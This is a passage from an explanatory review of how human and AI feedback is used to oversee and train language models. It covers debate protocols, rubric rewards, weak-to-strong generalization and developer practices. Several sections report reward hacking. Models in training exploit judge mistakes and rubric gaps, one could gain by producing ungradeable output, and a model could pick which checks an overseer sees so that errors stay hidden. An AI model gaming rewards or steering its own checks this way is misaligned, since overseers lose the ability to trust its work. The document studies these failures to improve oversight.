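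In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critics there were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they could add little. The judges also checked less for themselves. In a sample of its correct verdicts, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had verified the solution 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish whether the weak critic or the lack of checking mattered more.

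The judges did not do measurably better after a full debate than after reading only the critic's opening statement. So the successful part of this protocol is very close to CriticGPT's, except that the critic can also approve the answer.

The two experiments measured different abilities. Carro and colleagues tested whether a judge would give up a mistaken belief after hearing a case for each side, one of which was always false. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a judge could grade a solution that the proposer believed was correct. The critic could give Elasky and colleagues' judges something definite to check, because they could work through a program or compare a puzzle's patterns, while Carro and colleagues' participants were weighing claims about unfamiliar subjects. Elasky and colleagues had no human judges, so we don't yet know whether people would use the critic's argument as well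 as the better model judges did.

### Models that settle their own disagreements

In a debate, each model has to defend its side even if the other has convinced it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let models switch sides. Two strong models separately answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one of them was right. At each turn, the models looked for the crux, the claim or step their disagreement depended on, and then kept their own answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model gave the final verdict.

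For example, suppose we ask two models how long a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. One answers 1.3 seconds and the other 2.6. The crux is whether the first model counted the return journey. Once the models find this crux, the first can correct its answer, whereas in a debate it would have to keep defending 1.3.

The weaker judges were right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% with debate, 57.0% when both models argued their cases separately, and 62.1% with resolution. But for a slightly stronger judge, debate worked a little better than resolution.

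The judges contributed almost nothing to the 62.1%. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Ignoring the discussion and always taking the more accurate model's first answer would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time on average. A developer could find out which model was more accurate by testing both.

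The averages combine different results for the two pairs of models. For GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, resolution gave 67.6% accuracy, a little better than the 64.9% of the more accurate model alone. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it gave 56.5%, compared with 64.4% for Claude alone, which suggests that discussion can lead models to abandon a right answer as well as to adopt one.

Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both models settle on a wrong answer. One of the models had usually been right at the start, so their disagreement was the best warning of an error, and the discussion removed it. Paying a human judge who would also approve whatever the models agreed on would be pointless. The judge might be more useful if they saw the original disagreement and had time to investigate the main point in dispute. Jiang and colleagues tested only model judges and assumed that the models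 were trying to find the truth.

### When help turns into deference

An annotator who always accepts the assistant's verdict is exactly as accurate as the assistant. To find out whether people do better, researchers need to look separately at cases where the assistant is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind, did this with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters recruited through Prolific decided whether each sentence was accurate.

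The assistant was a model that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual raters working alone judged 75.1% correctly. People could contribute most on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or less, because it judged only 60.5% of those correctly, while a majority vote of unaided raters was correct on 71.3%.

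The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the assistant's output. When raters saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose from about 71% to between 84% and 86% on low-confidence sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy fell significantly below the 61.5% raters achieved without help. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters.

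Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations did better. Their accuracy was 79.3% where the assistant was right and 64.0% where it was wrong, so the evidence helped in the first case and did no detectable harm in the second. This was the only one of the nine forms of help for which both were true. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, made no significant difference in either case.

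Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and using a majority vote of raters who had evidence when it wasn't. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone, so it removed nearly 30% of the assistant's errors. People had to judge only about 15% of the sentences.

The evidence no longer helped in a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. In that round, seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate on the difficult sentences. A developer that gives annotators an assistant should therefore keep some of them working without it, to detect when the assistant starts to reduce accuracy.

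Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar division of work on a wider range of problems, including science questions, long reading passages and spotting deception. More than 420 people took part. The model, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish a 0.4-point improvement from no improvement.

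On 8.9% of all questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who knew exactly when to trust people over the model could have reached about 78%. But the model's confidence scores were about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones. Jain and colleagues' assistant had much more informative confidence scores, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Xu and colleagues' participants also weren't specialists, who might have added more on the science questions.

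Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. People mostly gained by adopting the model's correct answers. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. They also tended to settle on the model's first suggestion, even when the second was right.

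In another version, the model broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This worked well for reading passages but not for detecting deception. When the task was to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model's questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI was being deceptive, so people had no chance to report deception. Letting an assistant choose what people check can be as harmful as showing them a wrong verdict.

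Showing reviewers an AI's verdict does not always cause trouble. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that handle debt cases in which the defendant never responds. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages. The assistant recommends whether each requirement is met and links to the line or table that supports its recommendation.

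In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They gained most on requirements that involved a lot of searching. One reason may be that the links made the recommendations quick to check. If the assistant links to the page with the date of the last payment, a student can open it and see whether the creditor sued within the four-year limit. Web evidence about a disputed fact is harder to assess, because a better source may exist elsewhere. The students could also have worked out the answers from the file with enough time, so the test is better evidence about saving labour than about judging work beyond one's ability.

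Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, mention a 2024 fact-checking experiment in which a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. They propose that only a check with a known chance of exposing an error should count as evidence, and that explanations should not.

One of their examples is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements, such as not putting one speaker in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks requirements at random. If five are broken, each check has a 25% chance of finding a problem, and the chance that 11 checks all miss is about 4%. If only one is broken, the organiser needs 59 random checks to bring that chance below 5%, so going through all 20 in order would be quicker.

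An organiser who wrongly sees a clash in 2% of checks would reject a perfect schedule about 70% of the time over 59 checks, and about 20% over 11. The calculation also depends on the organiser choosing the requirements at random. If the model chooses them, it can present 15 that are met and leave out the five that aren't.

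## Training experiments on which human input works best

More accurate verdicts from annotators don't always produce a better model. One reason is that random mistakes largely cancel out, while training amplifies mistakes that annotators share. Annotators who get 10% of comparisons wrong at random may therefore be more useful than annotators who get only 5% wrong but whose mistakes all favor answers that cite invented sources.

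Verdicts also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 comparisons are easy and 100 are hard. An AI judge gets 99% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, while a person gets 90% and 70%. Overall, the AI judge is right 94% of the time and the person 88%. But the AI judge is guessing on the hard comparisons, and those may be the only ones the model can still learn from.

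The form of the input matters too. In an hour, a doctor can write an answer for the model to imitate, produce a few dozen rankings, or list what a good answer must contain. To find out which is most useful, researchers have to train a model on each and compare the results.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In rubric-based training, an expert writes criteria for a particular question and gives each one a number of points. The model in training then writes several answers. Another model, the judge, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. A program adds up the points and converts them into a reward, using the same formula by which HealthBench Professional scores answers:

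reward = (points earned − penalties) / maximum positive points

The reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers that score above the average for that question more likely, and answers below the average less likely.

Suppose a user writes that they have had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. A cardiologist gives an answer 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for telling them to sit and rest until it comes, and takes away 8 for suggesting they could drive to the hospital, so the maximum is 15.

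| The answer recommends | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance and rest | 15 | 1.00 |
| Ambulance | 10 | 0.67 |
| Ambulance and rest, or driving | 7 | 0.47 |
| Ambulance, or driving | 2 | 0.13 |

An answer that only recommended driving would score −0.53. Some developers don't allow negative rewards, but if they raise this score to zero, dangerous advice receives the same reward as a blank answer.

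Researchers use slightly different formulas. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) counts an avoided penalty as points earned, so the maximum here would be 23 and the answer that only recommends an ambulance would get 18/23, or 0.78. This adds 8 points to every answer, so it doesn't change how answers to the same question rank.

### Rubrics compared with ratings and demonstrations

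The best controlled comparison comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 conversations from the original HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. They varied what the model learned from. In the versions with rubrics, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating out of ten instead of adding up points.

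| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitating experts gave the worst result, but the best result also depended on reference answers, which a model had turned into criteria. This suggests that an expert's answer can be far more useful as a source of criteria than as a text to copy. A model that tries to meet the criteria can write a better answer than the expert's instead of copying its omissions.

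However, HealthBench favours models trained with rubrics because it grades answers with physicians' rubrics. A model that has learned to cover the points physicians usually list will do well, while an expert's brief answer may not. Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on science questions and tested them on multiple-choice questions, which are graded without rubrics. There the model trained with rubrics did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one trained on overall ratings, compared with up to 31% better on HealthBench. So the benefit extends beyond rubric-graded tests, but it is probably much smaller there.

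A rubric also has to fit the question. The model did worse when the researchers used the same criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", than when they used rubrics written for each question.

A model gave all the ratings, so none of these versions learned from people's preference comparisons. The closest evidence is about label accuracy. On four benchmarks, the rubric-based judge in *Open Rubric System* (2026) agreed with human preferences more often than reward models that give an answer a single score. Developers can also combine the two kinds of input. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used people's comparisons of research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. Rubrics written for each question predicted people's choices between new reports better than general criteria written by people.

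A developer would most like to see an experiment that pays one group of doctors to write rubrics and another to rank answers for the same number of hours, then trains a model on each group's work. Almost all the human work on rubrics comes at the start, because a model can then grade answers cheaply. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model judge graded every answer in a short training run for about $12. The run used 402 prompts with expert-written criteria, and the average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers also used the held-out prompts to pick the best of ten versions of the model.

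### Who should write the rubric

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, rubrics written by physicians and rubrics a model wrote from reference answers gave scores only 1.1 points apart, too close to say which were better. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, they did 2.8 points worse than the physicians'. It seems that someone has to supply the medical knowledge but doesn't have to write the rubrics.

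Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger gap when they tested judges instead of trained models. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. Human experts then wrote a short rubric for each question, usually four to six yes-or-no checks, without seeing the answers. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.9% with the human rubric. Across seven judges, replacing the judge's own rubric with a human one raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points.

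Writing more criteria didn't help the models much. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, but reached 75% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

The models' rubrics often missed hidden problems in the question. One user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. On safety questions, where the right answer is often to refuse, judges using their own rubrics mostly did worse than chance, while those using human rubrics were right about 90% of the time.

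The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. People also supplied the verdicts that counted as correct, so a model's rubric lost marks if it applied a different but defensible standard. Newer models may also be better at spotting a missing interest rate. Still, the two experiments fit together fairly well. They suggest that a model given a good answer can list what makes it good, but has more trouble noticing when a question shouldn't get the obvious kind of answer. If so, annotators' time is best spent on such questions.

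Annotators could also edit a model's rubric instead of writing one from scratch. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to behave safely, compared rubrics from three models with human-revised versions on 200 tasks. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that people mainly tightened criteria that were too lenient or too vague.

Penalties may need human attention most. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalties from their model-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing a useful penalty requires anticipating how a model will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and expertise. One of their rubrics is for a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is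 risky. An answer that used the formula and the patient's details correctly, then recommended all 780 units without a warning, would earn 8 of the 22 points and lose only 1. By the formula above, it would score 0.32, more than "I don't know" would get. A doctor would probably have made that penalty much larger.

Experts can also contribute by writing as they normally do. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics on which expert texts score as far as possible above the current model's attempts. The current model is then trained against those rubrics, and the process repeats until the rubrics can no longer separate the expert texts from the model's. This produced large gains over the starting model on sections of academic papers, continuations of prize-winning stories and parts of Wikipedia articles. The method lets good writers teach a model things they can't explain,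 but only while their writing is recognisably better than the model's.

### How models exploit rubrics

A model in training learns whatever earns points, which can include exploiting the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, measured these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a better one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers, but its grades played no part in training.

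With the cheap judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria the judge had just started giving credit for and measured the share of those credits that the whole panel rejected. With the cheap judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

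Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, hinted at a point without making it, or was on the right topic but made a different claim. Rubric writers can prevent some of these mistakes by splitting two-part criteria. For example, "Tells the user to call an ambulance and to rest" is easier to exploit than separate criteria for calling an ambulance and for resting.

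A better judge can't make up for a gap in the rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the better judge, the panel compared its answers with the original model's. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but the same members preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.1 points in completeness but fell by 0.9 in factual correctness and 2.9 in conciseness.

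Criteria that reward including content made up 90% of the rubrics' weight, while those that reward being correct or leaving content out made up less than 9%. The chest-pain rubric has the same weakness. An answer that earned all 15 points could still score 1.00 if it also gave a wrong dose of aspirin and three paragraphs about diet, because no criterion covers either.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics from an automated collection, so the experiment doesn't show that training on physicians' rubrics would turn out as badly. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, about 22% of the weight goes to being correct or leaving things out. The panel may also have disliked long answers more than a patient would, though that wouldn't easily explain why factual correctness fell.

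Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. Developers can also use automatic checks where they exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

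The software that calculates the reward can also have gaps. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models to write, an answer gets a reward of 0.4 if the grading fails. A model whose answer deserved 0.2 would therefore gain by writing something the judge couldn't grade.

These results suggest that annotators could also read the highest-scoring answers without looking at the rubric. If a doctor dislikes an answer that scored 1.00, the rubric is probably missing a criterion.

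### Human and AI preference labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, made an early comparison of human and AI labels. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate 10,000 demonstrations. Crowd workers and models each compared pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained a new version on each set of labels. Crowd workers then compared each version's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

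| Source of the labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 44% |
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 50% |
| Several models, with 25% of labels flipped at random | 43% |

GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, and another crowd worker did so 66% of the time. By this measure their labels were almost equally good, but the models trained on them differed by five points in win rate. Some of that gap could be chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The crowd workers who judged the models also came from the same small pool as those who had labelled the training data, so a model that had learned their tastes, such as a liking for long answers, had an advantage.

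Current models are far better judges than GPT-4 was in 2023, and annotators can now use them while labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this help improves a reward model. They started with one that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks and had the same annotators check further training data in three ways. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to that question needed. It rose to 74.2 when they could also use search engines, have code run and consult AI models, but had to make the final decision themselves.

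The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may not be real, because the three batches of data already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them. In a separate test, having models filter the data without human guidance added only 0.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from people who could look things up. But these are reward model scores, and Liu and colleagues themselves show that a higher score on one popular benchmark often doesn't carry over to others.

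### Sending only some comparisons to people

If people are expensive and models get the easy comparisons right, it makes sense to send people only the hard ones. These can be difficult to find because a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looked for labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest.

The researchers had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a reward model on those labels. If the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice much higher than the other answer, they trusted the label. If it scored the other answer much higher, GPT-4o had probably made a mistake, so they reversed the label automatically. People labelled the uncertain comparisons between these extremes, starting with those where the scores most strongly favoured the answer GPT-4o had rejected. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the human labels and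 the most trusted AI labels, and repeated the process several times.

The researchers used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset, then trained a language model on the relabelled data. The table gives that language model's win rate against the starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the two middle rows, people labelled 6% of the conversations and 7% of the summaries.

| Who labelled the data | Conversations | Reddit summaries |
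|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, and people on a random few | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, and people on the doubtful few | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

A human label was therefore most useful when the pattern in the AI labels gave no clear answer. On the conversations, having humans label those cases raised the win rate by 8.9 points, while having them label the same number of randomly chosen cases raised it by 3.3 points.

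Besides finding the right comparisons, the researchers counted each human label several times and left out the AI labels they trusted least. With those two steps, the reward model's accuracy on the conversations was 87.7% after five rounds, compared with 75.8% without them. The method also scored about two points higher than a dataset labelled entirely by people. Leaving out doubtful labels may explain this, since human labels contain mistakes too. But the lead is small and comes from a single model judge, so it is safer to call the two about equal.

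The method can miss a mistake that GPT-4o makes every time, because the mistake becomes part of the pattern and the affected comparisons look the most trustworthy. This weakness matters more as AI labellers improve. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the trusted labels, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data. That check would reveal that GPT-4o was getting the whole task wrong, but probably not that it was treating an invented source as real. A developer should therefore also have people check a larger random sample of the labels that seem certain.

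Liu and colleagues used human labels to direct the AI labelling. When their reward model got a human-labelled comparison wrong, they looked for eight similar comparisons to add. If it was right with 60% confidence, they looked for four, and with 90% confidence, one. Models then labelled these comparisons, using similar human-labelled ones as examples, so one careful human label could improve several AI labels.

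*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* describes a system that sends doubtful comparisons to a stronger model instead of a person. People are worth the extra cost only if they judge these comparisons better than the best model available. Xu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether they do, because it measured accuracy against the human labels, which made people right by definition.

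### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. Their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on gold labels for a task, then had it label new questions, and it made many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. Separately, they trained the larger model on gold labels to see how well it could have done.

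They reported the share of the lost performance that the larger model recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 75% of the time when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on gold labels, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or 50%. A large model that copied all the small model's mistakes would score 0%.

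On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it was trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. When the researchers also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers where they contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging for annotators because reward models learn from their labels to predict preferences.

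A student model can outperform its supervisor if it has already learned more than the labels contain. GPT-4 had learned a great deal about which statements are true from its pretraining, so the labels mainly had to indicate that the researchers wanted truth. The small model's mistakes were harder for GPT-4 to learn because they followed no simple rule.

Recent follow-ups have focused on why this works. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses it mathematically as a way of drawing out knowledge that the strong model already has, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also attributes the effect to pretraining. But large-scale pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the effect occurs even in very simple networks whose internal features are random, according to a 2025 proof cited in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for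 Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

If the theory about existing knowledge is right, annotators who make scattered mistakes can still improve a model with more knowledge than they have. Mistakes that annotators share are more dangerous. Burns and colleagues warned that a model may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because pretraining text is full of human errors. A model trained on many people's explanations that astronauts needed heavy boots can easily learn to give the answer annotators expect.

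The measure needs gold labels to score the student and to find the ceiling. On questions that no person can answer, a developer could train a model on weak labels but couldn't tell whether it had recovered 80% of the gap or none.

### When the final test is another judgment

Most of these experiments end with a person or a model judging the trained model's answers. If the judges miss the same errors as whoever supplied the training labels, the test can't detect the harm from those labels. If training replaces obvious errors with ones the judges can't see, their approval will rise even though no more answers are right, and the developer will conclude that the new kind of human input works very well.

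Dubois and colleagues found that when crowd workers both labelled the data and tested the models, training harder against the reward model improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse. When GPT-4 did both jobs, the win rate did not decline. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have wrongly concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the decline occurred partly because people's labels are less consistent, which makes the reward model less accurate.

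A different judge helps only if it has different blind spots, which is hard to know in advance. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the same judges but took away the rubric, and their result reversed. If they had tested only with the rubric, they would have reported a large improvement.

Tests with known answers avoid this problem, but few of these experiments include one. Gunjal and colleagues' multiple-choice questions are one such test. Wen and colleagues also used known answers, and so could detect that their models had become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

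Researchers could also use programming tests to compare kinds of human input. Programmers would write rubrics for one set of programs, rank a second set and edit a third, all without running any code. Researchers would train a separate model on each kind of input, then run each model's programs on tests that neither the programmers nor the models had seen. The scores would not depend on a judge's taste, though the result would apply most directly to programming.

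## What developers and annotation companies report doing

The companies with the strongest models disclose little about the people who help train them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI usually describe this work in a few paragraphs of a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, and rarely say how many judgments they bought. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to explain their methods in more detail. Most of what the public knows about annotators' daily work comes from journalists who have interviewed them or obtained their instructions. These sources show which jobs people do, but seldom how much each job improves the finished model.

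### Editing the better answer

After switching from demonstrations to rankings for Llama 2, Meta also let annotators edit answers for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators compared answers from two models and recorded how much better the preferred one was on a four-step scale. They could then improve the preferred answer by rewriting parts of it or telling the model what to change. For some prompts, Meta therefore had three ranked answers: the edited one, the preferred one and the rejected one.

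An annotator can contribute more by editing a model's answer than by writing one from scratch. If a model's account of Apollo 11 is excellent except for the year, the annotator can correct the year in a minute, and the result may be better than what either would have written alone.

Meta also used the rankings to train a reward model. Llama typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and Meta trained the next version to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. Meta ran this cycle six times. By then the model was writing most of the answers it learned to imitate, and people mainly helped decide which ones were worth imitating. Meta published the share of comparisons from each subject, but not the total number of comparisons.

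Ranking the edited answer first assumes that the edit improved it. That was reasonable in 2024, but the physicians in the HealthBench experiment could not, on average, improve the answers of later models. A developer that kept Meta's ordering with a much stronger model could be teaching it to prefer the annotators' mistakes. The developer could check by having someone else compare the original and edited answers without knowing which was which.

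### Judging by written principles

Annotators have to read answers to edit or rank them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model do much of this reading. They wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm and had a model answer provocative questions, criticise each answer using one of the principles and rewrite it. They then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers.

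Next, the model wrote pairs of answers, and a model judge chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers used the judge's probabilities as labels, so if the judge gave answer A an 80% chance of being better, the reward model's target was 80%. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. The model judge supplied 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, and people supplied 135,296 about helpfulness.

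Anthropic still uses this kind of AI feedback. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the document to generate training conversations, write answers that fit it and rank possible answers. The company also still pays people. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions workers from outside platforms who choose between answers and test the model's safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed to the news site 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models.

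OpenAI published its own principles, the Model Spec, in May 2024, at first largely as guidance for researchers and annotators. Later that year, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues explained in *Deliberative Alignment* how OpenAI had trained its reasoning models on written safety rules. They gave a model the relevant rules and had it reason about them before answering, so nobody had to write demonstrations. A judge model, which could also read the rules, picked out the good answers. The researchers removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on those answers, so that it learned to recall the rules itself. During reinforcement learning, the judge supplied the reward.

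This suits the role Coyne calls extension, since the designers have already written their standards down. A model judge is cheap to run and doesn't get tired, but if it misapplies a rule, it may repeat the mistake thousands of times, so someone at the company has to read enough of its verdicts to notice. Neither company has published how many verdicts people check, or what share of the comparisons about ordinary conversations now comes from models. Without those figures, readers can't safely infer from a published constitution that people have little left to do, or from leaked instructions that people do most of the judging.

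### Automatic checks in mathematics and code

Developers can often do without a judge when a question has a definite answer. The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics, programming and similar problems. In the first experiment, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran its code on tests, and rewarded correct results. A second, equally weighted reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and answer in the right places.

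The training algorithm compared 16 answers to the same question. Leaving aside the reward for layout, suppose four are right and score 1, and twelve are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets

(1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7

and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need a constant supply of questions that their latest model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and the supply runs down as the model improves.

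DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and gave it no demonstrations, partly because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on a 2024 competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no reward model for these problems because it expected the model in training to learn to exploit one.

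However, the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To fix this, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of the reasoning in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote many more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the released version on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning. The annotators improved only the model's explanations of the mathematics, and people could still judge those explanations well.

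A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a number. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, also from 2025, describes how DeepSeek trained models to assess proofs. Experts scored a set of proofs, and DeepSeek used their scores to train a model to find faults. It then trained another model to check whether those faults were real. To label a new proof, the system reviewed it many times and kept a reported fault only if most of the checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, the system replaced all human labeling. DeepSeek found that the system's labels agreed well with the experts' judgments, though this comparison can't reveal faults that both missed.

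On open-ended questions, the same developers use model judges. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reports using automatic checks for reasoning tasks and, for general tasks, a model judge with a separate rubric for each prompt. It does not specify how much of the rubric writing people did. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had its Kimi K2 model compare its own answers using rubrics in 2025, and its data team wrote some of those rubrics by hand.

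### Tasks, rubrics and simulated workplaces

Developers would like the same kind of feedback for office work, but no program can check whether a financial analysis is good. AI companies are therefore collectively paying billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for a job well done, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers.

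Dzieza found a long chain of jobs in which some people write rubrics and others grade them. Others score a model's answers against a rubric, or write a "golden output", an ideal answer that satisfies the rubric. Some then have to explain every step they took, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model can learn the same steps.

People still write demonstrations in 2026. On one project for Mercor, which recruits experts and sells their work to AI developers, hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, an ideal answer and then a checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. The managers didn't tell them how the customer would use their work. The customer may have trained a model to imitate the answers, but Gunjal and colleagues got much better results by using reference answers as a source of criteria instead, and the checklist suggests that this customer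 wanted the answers at least partly for that purpose.

According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), customers use contractors' rubrics both to train models and to evaluate them. If the same people write the training and evaluation rubrics under the same instructions, the two sets will have the same gaps.

Customers often accept only "stumpers", tasks that their current model fails. This makes sense because a model learns little in reinforcement learning from a question it always gets right. Stumpers become harder to find as models improve. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had been submitting three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. The project ended, and five months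 later he had not found another.

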